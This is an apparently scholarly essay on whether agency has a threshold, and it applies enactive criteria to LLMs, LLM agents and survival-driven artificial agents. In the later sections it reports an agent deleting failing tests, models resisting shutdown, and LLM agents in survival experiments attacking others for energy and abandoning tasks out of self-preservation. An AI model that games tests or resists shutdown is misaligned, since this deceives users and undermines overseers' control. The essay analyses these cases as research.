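Solé and colleagues add that continuum and threshold views both depend on assumptions about which features of organisation matter. A continuum theorist who puts a thermostat and a bacterium on one scale has to choose something they share, such as holding a quantity near a setpoint, and treat it as what agency consists of.

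### A cut-off that nobody chose

The model cell allows a more direct reply. As its nutrient supply *R* falls from 2.1 to 2.01, the store at which it can live falls from about 1.37 to 1.11, while the point of no return rises from about 0.73 to 0.90. The two meet at a store of 1 when *R* = 2, and below that supply the cell has no living state. A smooth change in supply therefore produces an abrupt change in what can happen to the cell, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. The boundary at *R* = 2 follows from the equation rather than being chosen by the modeller.

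The claim that slight differences never matter has a counterexample. Suppose *R* now depends on how good a cell's catalysts are, with the surroundings held constant. A chemist makes 20 cells with *R* values from 1.905 to 2.095 in steps of 0.01, so neighbouring cells differ by about half a percent. The first ten run down whatever store they start with, while the last ten can maintain themselves if they start with enough. The tenth and eleventh cells are as similar as any other neighbours, yet only the eleventh has a living state.

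Barandiaran similarly describes the transition from simple physical patterns to organised systems as "non-linear (yet continuous)". One of his examples of self-organisation is the convection cell, which forms when heating reaches a critical point and small fluctuations grow into a circulating pattern.

The bifurcation supports only part of the threshold, though. It separates cells that can maintain themselves from cells that can't, but agency also requires modulating the coupling with the environment, and modulation can develop gradually. In a series of cells, each might swim more slowly when starving than the one before, until the last does not move. Swimming a little is sharply different from not swimming at all, but a cell that moved a hair's breadth in its lifetime would hardly be a clear case of an agent.

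### How strong a dependence has to be

A continuum theorist can also reply that the modeller made the important choices before calculating anything. The equation already represents the cell as one thing. For a real cell, someone has to decide which processes to list, how strongly they must depend on one another, and over what period.

Consider a tree with a fungus on its roots. The leaves provide sugar for the fungus, and the fungal threads in the soil bring minerals to the roots:

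roots ⇄ leaves → fungus in the roots ⇄ fungus in the soil → roots

Suppose an experimenter blocks one process at a time for a month, holds the others steady, and measures how much each dependent process slows down. The results below are invented.

| Blocked process | Dependent process | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Roots | 90% |
| Roots | Leaves | 80% |
| Leaves | Fungus in the roots | 60% |
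| Fungus in the soil | Fungus in the roots | 90% |
| Fungus in the roots | Fungus in the soil | 85% |
| Fungus in the soil | Roots | 20% |

An individual here is the largest set of processes that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. How many individuals there are depends on how large a slowdown has to be before it counts as dependence:

| Slowdown required | Individuals |
|---|---|
| 10% | One: the tree and the fungus together |
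| 30% | Two: the tree and the fungus |
| 82% | One: the fungus |
| 95% | None |

The number of individuals also depends on the period chosen and the list of processes. If the roots had slowed by 50% after a year without minerals, the tree and the fungus would count as one individual instead of two under a 30% requirement. Someone who didn't know about the fungus's threads in the soil would leave them off the list and find only the tree.

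The best reply for a threshold theorist is that the 2009 definition does not mention percentages. It requires that a process would run down outside the network, and the system's own dynamics can determine whether it would, so nobody has to choose a required strength. Suppose the tree behaves like the model cell and losing the fungus cuts its *R* by 20%. An *R* of 2.6 would fall to 2.08 and the tree would survive, but an *R* of 2.4 would fall to 1.92 and the tree would die. Only the second tree needs the fungus to live, although both would lose the same percentage.

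This reply has the odd consequence that, if *R* depends on the soil, a tree could belong to a larger individual in poor soil and be an individual by itself in rich soil. Individuality would then depend on circumstances, but not on an observer.

The choice of period is harder to remove. At a supply of 1.8, the model cell's store takes about 8 units of time to fall from 1.5 to 0.5. At 1.99 it takes about 56, so the cell replaces its molecules dozens of times before it collapses. Every organism eventually runs down too, so the cell's eventual collapse is not enough to show that it doesn't maintain itself.

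*A Matter of Time* emphasises that an organism's constraints act, decay and get rebuilt on different timescales. That suggests basing the period on the system, for example by asking whether the system lasts much longer than its parts. By this standard the cell at 1.99 arguably maintains itself for a while, so the exact cut-off at 2 becomes a narrow band. Far from the band, the choice of period hardly matters, because a cell with a supply of 1 collapses quickly and a cell with a supply of 3 can last as long as the supply does. The strength-of-dependence objection therefore shows that the boundary is blurred and that some pairs of organisms are hard to count, but it doesn't show that bacteria and stones differ only by our choice.

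### Whether it is the right line

A threshold can be real without marking where agency begins. Convection in a liquid starts at a critical point that isn't a matter of convention, but nobody thinks the liquid becomes an agent there. Threshold theorists therefore have to show that self-maintaining systems differ from other things in a way that makes them agents.

Some researchers doubt that there is one correct threshold. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and treats self-maintenance as the basis of some of them. Its own concept requires deliberation using a model of the world, because the paper is about decision-making and free will. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* divides agency into levels and accepts that researchers may disagree about which level should be called agency. On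 this approach, researchers could call some systems "self-maintaining regulators" and others "deliberators", and the only remaining disagreement would be about how to use the word "agent".

One possible reason to reserve the word "agent" for self-maintaining systems is that doing so explains more. Barandiaran observes that a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can set millions of people travelling, whereas pushing their bodies the same distance would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. But a spark can burn down a forest, so large effects from small triggers are not unique to agents. He also quotes Denis Walsh's claim that if we hold a system's goal constant and vary the conditions, the means change systematically. This test is more specific, but a thermostat also passes it, since it switches the heater on or off as the room's temperature changes.

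Self-maintenance adds an explanation of why a system has its goals and when it will drop them. The bacterium *Azospirillum* stops swimming towards an attractant when it has another food, which makes sense if it swims because it needs to eat. A thermostat, which does not maintain itself, goes on heating an empty house. Self-maintenance does not explain all behaviour equally well, however. Some of the chemicals that attract *E. coli* are useless to it, and its receptors explain this attraction better than its needs do.

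The brevity of goal-based explanations is not enough to justify the threshold. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) find that such explanations can be shorter and less computationally demanding than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses, though they risk leaving something out. These advantages are good reasons to use goal-based explanations in biology. But a thermostat's behaviour can also be explained briefly by its goal, and Levin would take that as support for his view.

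The threshold account's fit with clear cases gives it weaker support. It classifies stones and bacteria as many people would, but its proponents designed it with bacteria in mind. Someone who starts from human deliberation may not regard a bacterium as a clear case.

The most promising justification for the threshold is that its three conditions may share a basis. If the same organisation tends to make something an individual, a source of activity and a subject of norms, then the word "agent" refers to features that occur together for a reason. Knowing that a system maintains itself would then help us predict how it is likely to behave. A category that combined three unrelated requirements would not support such predictions.

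Self-maintenance and seeking do not always occur together, since a bacterium inside a well-supplied host may maintain itself without needing to seek anything. *A Matter of Time* treats a system as autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints internally, but as an agent only if it also adjusts its coupling with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. These conditions form a partial order, in which some include others and some cannot be ranked against each other. On this view, self-maintenance is a real step on one route to agency but is not enough for it.

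*A Matter of Time* also groups the 2009 account with theories that make agency too easy to attain by equating it with stability or goal-directedness. That seems unfair, because Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde explicitly require an agent to have norms of its own. But the hurricane that happens to drift over warm water shows that their wording can count something as an agent when it isn't regulating itself.

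### A floor with degrees above it

An account can set a minimum for agency and still allow degrees above it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defends such a position for AI systems. It requires standing intent, perception of a situation, appraisal of what is significant, selection under constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. On this account, a system that lacks any one of these five elements is not an agent, however capable it is. Among systems that have all five, other features affect the degree of agency, so the minimum is "a floor, not a score". The five do not include self-maintenance, which enactive accounts require, so one can accept a minimum without accepting theirs.

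The threshold is vague, because an element counts even if the system has it only as a "partial" structure. Someone still has to decide how much of an appraisal is enough. Listing the required elements does not remove this vagueness, which is no worse than that of other boundaries.

Agency could begin at a threshold in two ways. It might jump, like the store of the model cell, which has no stable level between 0 and 1. Or it might grow continuously from zero, as the speed of circulation does in the standard model of convection when the heating passes the critical point. In that case, systems just above the threshold have hardly any agency and differ very little in practice from those just below it. A threshold theorist can accept this and still hold that the systems below the threshold have no agency.

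In practice, both this position and Levin's continuum account stop attributing agency somewhere. Levin, for example, does not credit a thermos flask with knowledge. The two accounts differ in what would change that verdict. Levin could credit the flask with a little agency if treating it as having goals turned out to be a better way to predict what it does, whereas a floor account would require a change in the flask itself.

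Threshold theorists can accept much of what continuum theorists say about systems above the threshold. Levin, for example, denies that agency is a single quantity and describes its degree as shorthand for the size and shape of many capacities. One system may therefore have better memory and another a wider range of goals, with no fact about which has more agency overall.

Even people who favour continuity sometimes want a lower limit. Joy (2023), in *On the Genesis, Continuum, and the Lowest Bound of Selves*, traces selves far beyond human beings and quotes Darwin's remark that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". Darwin's comparison covered only animals and did not extend to devices such as thermostats. Joy lists excessive permissiveness among the challenges for Levin's goal-based model of the self, and recommends a criterion that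 only biological organisms would meet. Unless something about the organisation of organisms explains this restriction, the criterion would be open to Levin's charge of arbitrariness.

### The cost of each error

Levin argues that scientists worry too much about overattributing agency. He calls their fear of goal-based explanations "teleophobia" and says it leads to Type 2 errors, the statistical term for failing to detect something that is there. He thinks these errors hold back medicine and engineering and are also ethically harmful. He considers overattribution to simple systems rare, and thinks there is no such thing as anthropomorphising, because humans have no unique essence that we could wrongly project onto other things.

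One of Levin's examples is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. When researchers expose planarians to barium, their heads burst, but they soon grow new ones that tolerate it. Planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, but their cells solve the problem by changing the activity of relatively few genes. Levin describes this as a search through a huge space of possible responses. A biologist who refused to think of cells as solving problems might never ask how they find the right genes.

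That is a cost of refusing to use a method, which a threshold does not require. A biologist can investigate how cells search without first deciding whether the tissue is an agent. The ethical cost is more directly relevant. If a system can fare well or badly and we wrongly classify it as a mere mechanism, we may harm it without noticing. (Whether all agents can be harmed in a morally important way is a further question.)

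Overattribution also causes problems. Solé and colleagues report the worry that permissive definitions trivialise cognition by extending it to anything that responds or organises itself. Researchers who explain behaviour by a goal may also stop looking for its mechanism. People overattribute agency easily. Barandiaran cites evidence that they see intentions in shapes moving on a screen, and that infants do so by 12 months. If people blame a device for a decision that its makers built into it, the makers may escape responsibility.

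The relative size of these costs can guide how we act when we are unsure. Let *p* be the probability that a system is an agent, *U* the cost of wrongly treating an agent as a non-agent, and *O* the cost of the opposite error. If correct treatment costs nothing, it is better to treat the system as an agent when

p > O / (O + U)

For a cheap experiment that tries to train a tissue, missing a real capacity might be nine times as bad as a failed attempt. The experiment is then worth trying if the probability that the tissue has the capacity is above 10%. In deciding whether to hold a system responsible in place of its makers, wrongly holding it responsible might be nine times as bad as wrongly excusing it, and we should then require a probability above 90%.

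These cut-offs depend on our purposes, as Levin says estimates of agency do. But they are cut-offs for how we act, and do not make the system more or less of an agent. A threshold theorist can therefore accept Levin's case for generous experiments without accepting a pure continuum. A continuum also leaves room for error, since someone who attributes a little agency to every feedback loop will never wrongly put one at zero, but may still attribute far too much or far too little to a system.

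The enactive threshold is most likely to underattribute agency when a system has some marks of agency but lacks others. For example, a system might model its situation, compare options and revise its plans, but do nothing to keep itself in existence. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* would count such deliberation as central to agency, while the 2009 definition would exclude the system however well it deliberated.

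## Language models and AI agents judged by the criteria

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this a practical problem. An LLM predicts what comes next in a text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with software that gives it tools and memory and lets it continue over many steps. In *Transforming Agency* (2024; revised journal version 2025), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition to these systems and conclude that LLMs are not agents, even with the extra software.

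### The verdict condition by condition

Their argument depends partly on how engineers make an LLM. Training starts with a network whose billions of adjustable numbers, called "weights", are random. The network receives the beginning of a text, such as "Elephants don't play", and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A formula called a loss function then scores the result. A common choice is

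loss = −log p(the word that actually came next)

If the network gives "chess" a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and if it gives 90%, the loss is about 0.1. The training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later stages reward the model for answers that people, or other models, rate highly. Using the model after training normally doesn't change its weights.

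Barandiaran and Almendros hold that an LLM fails the individuality condition because it does not produce or sustain itself. Engineers build it and keep it running, and its own activity does not directly affect it. They also find it hard to say whether the system would be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

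An LLM fails the normativity condition because its standards come from the loss function and from other people's ratings, and because its continued existence does not depend on how well it does. As a sign of this, they note that LLMs can often identify their own mistakes when asked but otherwise carry on. They call an LLM's output "purpose-structured" because the model learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded" because later training keeps the output within limits people accept, but neither makes the purposes the model's own.

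The model fails interactional asymmetry only in part. A prompt sets off a computation that follows a fixed course to the next output. But each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, and an LLM agent can also write plans, consult notes and use tools. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and gets by with notes and photographs. They say that with such aids, an LLM can partly alter the course of its computation as it goes.

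### The interlocutor automaton

If LLMs are not agents, we need another way to describe what they do. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations from actions. An operation is a sequence of events that an observer can interpret as leading to some end state, whereas an action gets its purpose from the agent performing it. Translating a letter, for example, can be an action when a person does it and an operation when a machine does.

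They classify an LLM as an "interlocutor automaton". They call it an automaton because it carries out long sequences of operations without supervision but does not define its own identity or norms. It is also an interlocutor, both because it can take part in a conversation and because it stands between its users and the written knowledge it was trained on, like "a library-that-talks". The user imagines the rest of the conversation partner, much as we do when we imagine talking to an absent friend, but the LLM's replies come from outside the user's mind.

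With this category, Barandiaran and Almendros avoid dismissing LLMs as "stochastic parrots", a well-known description of them as programs that stitch words together by probability. They object that parrots, unlike LLMs, are agents, and that LLMs have abilities parrots lack. LLMs can take instructions in ordinary language, instruct themselves or other models, and partly check whether a result matches the stated goal. For the same reason, Barandiaran and Almendros reverse the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of AI as "agency without intelligence" and speak of collective intelligence without agency.

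The word "interlocutor" suits a chatbot better than a system that spends hours repairing software without talking to anyone. The important claim about such a system is that it is an automaton, which depends entirely on whether the verdict on the three conditions is right.

### What has changed since the argument appeared

Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that a language model on its own has no memory and that LLM agents scored far below people on tests of multi-step work. They attributed the poor scores partly to errors that accumulate when nobody corrects them. For example, a system that designs and follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy may still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge.

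Small differences in the error rate greatly change how many steps a system is likely to complete. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the task and each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of finishing *n* steps is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at 35 steps. With a 99.9% success rate per step, the chance falls below half at 693 steps.

AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version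 of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon does not measure how long a model can run, and a model still fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that LLM agents cannot manage extended work.

Agents can keep records between sessions, and ordinary scheduling software can start one every morning without anyone typing a prompt. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) say in *Incorporating Machine-Others* that interactions with LLMs do not take place without human prompting. That is reasonable for the conversations they mainly discuss, but too strong for LLM agents in general, unless setting up the schedule counts as a prompt. Even then, it should not count for much against the system's agency, because a technician also sets up the conditions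 for a bacterium in a dish. Interactional asymmetry concerns what a system does now to its coupling with its environment, and an LLM agent changes the conditions of that coupling when it installs a program that alters the information it receives from then on.

The premises of the 2024 argument have therefore aged differently:

| Premise | Does it still hold? | Which condition does it concern? |
|---|---|---|
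| The system has no memory | Not for agents with stored records | Asymmetry |
| It only reacts to prompts | Not for scheduled agents, once someone has set them up | Asymmetry |
| It does badly at long tasks | Much less than it did | None directly |
| It notices mistakes only when asked | Less clearly, since developers now train models to check their reasoning | Normativity |
| It does not produce or sustain itself | Yes | Individuality |
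| Its standards come from outside | Yes, unless training can make them its own | Normativity |

The last two premises do not depend on performance. Even if METR measured a system's time horizon at ten years, the system's work might still do nothing to sustain the system.

### Looking for the individual

It matters which system these premises describe, because someone could accept that the weights are not an agent and still think that running them on a computer produces one.

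The weights are the easiest candidate to judge. They are a file of numbers that stays the same whether or not anyone uses it, and thousands of computers can run copies of it at once. Deleting the file destroys it, as grinding destroys a stone, but the file does not have to do anything to keep itself from decaying.

A single run at least consists of activity. Each word depends on the prompt and the words before it, and helps determine the words after it. But the words do not support each other, because later words do nothing to maintain earlier ones. The software keeps calling the model, however good or bad the text is, until the model produces a stop signal or reaches a limit. So a run does not keep itself going by doing well. It usually ends when it completes its task, whereas a bacterium that finds food goes on living.

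Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is hard even to identify an LLM agent. They hold that nothing can be an agent unless it meets four conditions:

- **Identifiability:** we can tell it apart from its environment and from other agents.
- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent during a session.
- **Persistence:** it remains the same agent from one session to another.
- **Consistency:** its description and its actions do not contradict each other.

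Perrier and Bennett trace the difficulty to four features of LLMs: they keep no record of earlier exchanges, their output is partly random, small changes in wording can alter what they do, and they interact with the world only through text or similar data. In the simplest case, a model called once without memory or tools, the only evidence of an agent is one prompt and one reply. Perrier and Bennett see no clear way to separate this supposed agent from the model, the prompt or the situation that the text describes.

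Randomness is the weakest part of Perrier and Bennett's case, since bacteria tumble in random directions and remain the same bacteria. Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because a system whose goals change when someone rephrases an instruction hardly has stable goals. But their identity conditions concern whether an *observer* can recognise the same agent again, and a stone meets most of them. An LLM agent with perfectly stable behaviour would satisfy these conditions without meeting the individuality condition, which requires the system to establish its own boundary.

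A language model with memory and tools is a better candidate for minimal agency. Perrier and Bennett reply that the memory only carries text forward, so the agent's apparent persistence depends on how a user selects and summarises that text. This reply is weaker when the agent writes the summaries itself. Suppose an agent has room for only a short file of notes and rewrites it after every session. If a particular note has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 sessions. But suppose the note is an instruction to read the project log each morning, and reading the log leads the agent to write the note again. The note and the behaviour then sustain each other, and either would probably lapse without the other.

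This resembles the self-sustaining habits in Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot. It is perhaps the closest an ordinary LLM agent comes to meeting the individuality condition, but the individual would be the habit and not the agent, because the model, its tools and its other notes would all remain if the habit disappeared. Nothing detects that the note is in danger of being lost, and a mistaken note could perpetuate itself in the same way.

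Having several LLM agents work together does not obviously change the result. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that systems given different roles and allowed to negotiate can become more adaptable and look more like agents, but that they still only coordinate under protocols people designed. Under the 2009 definition, this human design does not settle the question, because origins do not matter. The definition requires the members' work to keep the group in existence, so a group that dissolves when it finishes a project does not qualify.

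The last candidate for agency is the whole service, including its data centres, engineers and customers. Barandiaran and Almendros stress that LLMs rely on large amounts of energy and on people who prepare data and check outputs, often for low pay. *The material agency of a large language model* (2025) describes a hidden network of workers, technology companies and environmental and technological agents.

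Subscriptions pay for the staff and computers that provide the service, so the company providing it has as good a claim to individuality as any other company. But then the possible agent is the company, and the model is one of its parts, roughly as an enzyme is part of a cell. Not everything in the wider network is part of the individual either, since many of the workers could find other jobs if the service closed.

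| Candidate | Does it sustain itself? | Does it modulate its coupling? | Does it have norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | No | No |
| One run | No | Yes, if it has suitable tools | No |
| The model with memory and tools | No, though a habit within it might | Yes | No |
| The whole service | Possibly, as a company | Yes | Possibly, as a company |

### Evaluating oneself and setting the standard

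The entries on norms are the most open to dispute, because modern AI systems do adjust their behaviour in response to success and failure. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses come from the system itself.

A control system such as a thermostat can register at each moment how far it is from a target, but somebody else sets the target. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more reward, allows a richer evaluation. The learner can judge a whole course of behaviour by what it leads to, usually by estimating a sum such as

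G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a route that brings a reward of 5 immediately is worth 5, while a detour that brings nothing and then 10 is worth 9. The learner can therefore come to prefer the detour. But an engineer decided what earns a reward, so Rafiee and Sutton conclude that the learner evaluates itself by a standard from outside.

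They rate LLMs lower, arguing that these models imitate human text and cannot evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. This seems too harsh on current systems. Developers also train LLMs with reinforcement learning, and an LLM agent can test a program it has written and correct what fails. The test result comes from outside the model, but a bacterium also relies on sugar in its surroundings to detect whether it is swimming the right way. A system can need outside information about whether it has succeeded without having its standard of success set from outside. LLM agents now belong with the reinforcement learners, as systems that can evaluate what they do by standards people set.

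The source of the standard matters because a learning system's organisation is compatible with almost any standard, whereas a bacterium's organisation rules some out. If an engineer reversed the sign of every reward before training, the system would learn to pursue what it would otherwise have avoided, often just as skilfully, and would be no closer to breaking down. A bacterium with a mutation that made it swim away from every food would starve.

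Curiosity-driven systems are a partial exception. Engineers reward them for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, and reversing that reward would tend to leave them less competent. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent might consist in preserving its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. If competence counts, a curious learner has something of its own to maintain. But it could lose all its skills and keep running, so its existence does not yet depend on its competence. An engineer would have to add that dependence, as a few projects have tried to do by giving agents something they need to survive.

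### Training as a substitute for evolution

A defender of artificial agency can reply that evolution also shaped the bacterium from outside. Training keeps changes to a model that lower its loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. The selected-effects theory bases norms on this kind of history, so on that theory parts of a trained model could have functions and could malfunction. If one part of a network lowered the loss by matching brackets in computer code, matching brackets would be its function, and a later failure to match them would be a malfunction, even though no engineer wrote that standard down.

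Training differs from natural selection in that it calculates a correction and applies it to a single network, while selection works through many organisms that survive and reproduce at different rates. But a theory of functions could probably be widened to include both. Threshold theorists do better to reply that functions are not enough for agency, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but is not an agent. Training might likewise explain what parts of a model are supposed to do without making the model a system that acts on its own behalf.

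The objection still has some force against an account that bases all norms on self-maintenance, because the norm for the Pacific salmon's last journey seems to come from evolutionary history. If norms can come from history, a threshold theorist cannot reject a model's trained goals merely because they do too. The theorist would have to reply that the salmon, unlike the model, was already an individual to which the norm could belong. The argument would then depend mostly on individuality, the criterion on which the case against LLMs is strongest.

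### Whether the conditions only describe cells

The three conditions do not require chemistry, and Barandiaran and Almendros explicitly leave open whether new forms of digital organisation could produce genuine agency. This counts against the suspicion that the conditions merely list what is special about cells, which would make it unsurprising that software fails them. Still, someone who does not start from bacteria may have reason to try different conditions.

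Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold that depends on a system's individual history and deliberately does not require life or consciousness. They also consider the system's repertoire and environment, and they require its actions to shape all three in return. They discuss two LLM systems from 2023 that each have part of what the threshold requires.

In one system, software characters live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a paragraph describing who it is, stores what happens to it, and consults these memories to make plans. When one character received the task of organising a Valentine's party, others heard about it, and some changed their plans for the day to attend. The other system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to search the web, read manuals, write programs and operate laboratory equipment, and carried out real chemical reactions. But its tools were fixed,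 and it started afresh after each experiment.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a system could be an agent if it combined a memory like Smallville's with tools like Coscientist's and could learn or write new tools. They expected someone to build one soon. An LLM agent that keeps its own records, writes programs for later use and forms new goals from what it has learned would nearly meet their conditions, but it would fail the 2009 definition.

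Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also defend using a threshold for AI against Symons and Abumusab, who argue that studying degrees and dimensions of agency is a better way to understand how LLMs affect society. They reply that we rely on machines but trust agents, so it matters whether a system is an agent or only resembles one. Reliance and trust do seem to differ, but the line between them doesn't seem to match the line between non-agents and agents, since a cat is an agent on their account and few people would trust one with their finances.

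Functional accounts go further by making agency depend only on what a system's states do, such as representing the world and guiding behaviour towards a goal. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model to look ahead can act for reasons. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes an AI system by a profile that includes its goal-directedness, autonomy in the ordinary sense, planning and influence on the world.

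Barandiaran and Almendros object that accounts based on information processing are too liberal, because not every output is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, for example, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. A functional theorist can draw the same distinction by saying that a goal guides the reaching but not the wind. Also requiring agents to learn from consequences would exclude ordinary thermostats, but it might exclude some bacteria too.

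Functional accounts are therefore serious competitors to the enactive threshold and need not attribute agency to everything. They explain better why an LLM agent changes its plan when a test fails. The enactive account explains better why it matters to a bacterium whether its plan works, in the thin sense that the bacterium will otherwise cease to exist. Most of the disagreement about LLM agents comes down to which of these two things a theory of agency should explain. (An LLM's weights usually stop changing after training, so a functional theorist who requires learning must also decide whether past learning is enough.)

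### Competence below the threshold

Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a machine could complete long tasks efficiently without being a genuine agent. If their verdict is right, METR's results suggest that it can, at least for many tasks that would take a person several hours. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, also separate agency from intelligence. They object that tests of AI agents mix the two by measuring how many tasks a system can complete, or how long a task it can complete. They propose measuring how consistently a system keeps its preferences, how well it works without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. None of these measures requires the goal to be the system's own, so a system could score highly on all three and still fail the normativity condition.

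Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the absence of genuine agency might be an intended safety feature, since a system able to create its own norms could revolt against the people it works for. But a system can also cause harm by pursuing a target that someone else gave it. An LLM agent told to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests that fail. It needs only a badly specified target and enough skill to find the shortcut, not norms of its own. Boddy and Joseph note that researchers have reported models resisting attempts to shut them down. A system might do this simply because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

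Judging that a system is not an agent does not make anyone less responsible for the harm it causes. *Asymmetric Communication* discusses weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and argues that calling them autonomous agents obscures the people who authorised their use. Such a weapon may still be very good at finding its target, so the people who deploy it have to plan for what it can do, whether or not it acts on its own behalf.

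## Artificial agents built with a survival condition

An ordinary LLM agent does nothing to keep itself in existence, so succeeding or failing at a task makes it no better or worse off. Several researchers have tried to change this by building agents that stop running if they do badly. Some have to find food in a simulated world, and others have to pay for their own computation.

### Hunger as an input

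Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, ask what it would take for a robot's goals to be its own. They begin with Jonas's comparison between a target-seeking torpedo and an organism, which exists only as long as it keeps going. The torpedo has sensors, a motor and a feedback loop, but it can be running or at rest, and "in either state the machine exists".

Giving a machine a motive signal does not remove this difference. The cognitive scientist Domenico Parisi described a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke argue that saying this robot wants a drink is a metaphor at best, because only an observer gives the inputs that meaning.

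Homeostatic reinforcement learning goes a step further and bases the reward on such signals. The designer picks some internal variables *x* and a setpoint *s* for each. A common way to measure the system's overall need, *D*, is to add up the squared distances from the setpoints:

D = Σ (xᵢ − sᵢ)²

reward = D before the action − D after it

Suppose energy has a setpoint of 1 and every other variable is at its setpoint. If energy is 0.5, *D* is 0.25. A meal that raises energy to 0.8 lowers *D* to 0.04, so it earns a reward of 0.21. If energy is already 0.9, the same meal raises it past the setpoint to 1.2 and earns −0.03. The system can therefore learn to eat when it is low on energy and to stop when it is full, without a separate reward for eating.

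In Rafiee and Sutton's terms, this system evaluates its own behaviour, but by an external standard. If the designer changed the energy setpoint to 0.2, the system would learn to keep its tank nearly empty and would be no worse off. Froese and Ziemke make a similar point about a hypothetical robot that must keep moving around a table without falling off. If an experimenter added the rule that it must stay on the left half, crossing the middle would count as a failure, but it would matter only to the experimenter.

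Froese and Ziemke propose two design principles for "enactive AI". The first is that a system must generate its own identity at some level of description, and the second is based on Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity. They consider both necessary for a system to have its own perspective, but do not claim that they are sufficient. They infer from the first principle that engineers cannot build such an agent directly and must instead design surroundings in which one will form. That conclusion seems too strong, since a bacterium assembled by chemists would maintain itself as well as any other. The principle should concern what keeps the system in existence, regardless of who built it.

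### Language models told that they can die

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed LLM agents on a simulated grid with scattered energy sources. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and each source provided 50. The researchers gave the agents no goal in the prompt, but told them that they would die if their energy ran out and that they could kill other agents to take their energy.

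In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Attacking could roughly double an agent's remaining time but could not save it. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, in which case 83% is five out of six.

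Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, nearly all models complied every time. When the route crossed a poison zone, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for three of the eight models and stayed at 100% for three others. Masumori and Ikegami take this to show that self-preservation can override a task. However, they had told the agents in the prompt that entering the poison would soon kill them, and even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route. Some of the agents that held back may simply have treated the task as impossible.

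GPT-4o's attack rate fell from five in six to one in six when the prompt included an added sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. With so few trials, a gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. One Gemini model stopped attacking, and the other attacked as often as before. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression without the sentence may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But an agent stopped at zero energy with or without the sentence. Only the description had changed, and a starving bacterium's need for food doesn't depend on how its situation is described.

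Their explanation is that models learn to reproduce the reasoning about survival that is common in human writing. This fits the results well, but it explains only why a model behaves as if it needed to survive, not why it would need to.

### Six agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea outside simulation. They gave six LLM agents access to the internet, messaging, payment services and a long-term memory, and reported on about twelve weeks of continuous operation, up to mid-June 2026. The agents had no assigned task. A scheduler activated each one at intervals. Each call to its language model drew on a budget, and running out of money counted as death.

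The language model keeps no memory between sessions, so each time the agent wakes, the software gives the model text files that describe who it is and how to act. The agent can rewrite these files. Early in the run, the scheduler woke the first agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent took the name "sami" and rewrote its identity file as a letter that began, "To the next self who wakes up: good morning." The researchers later let agents set the interval themselves.

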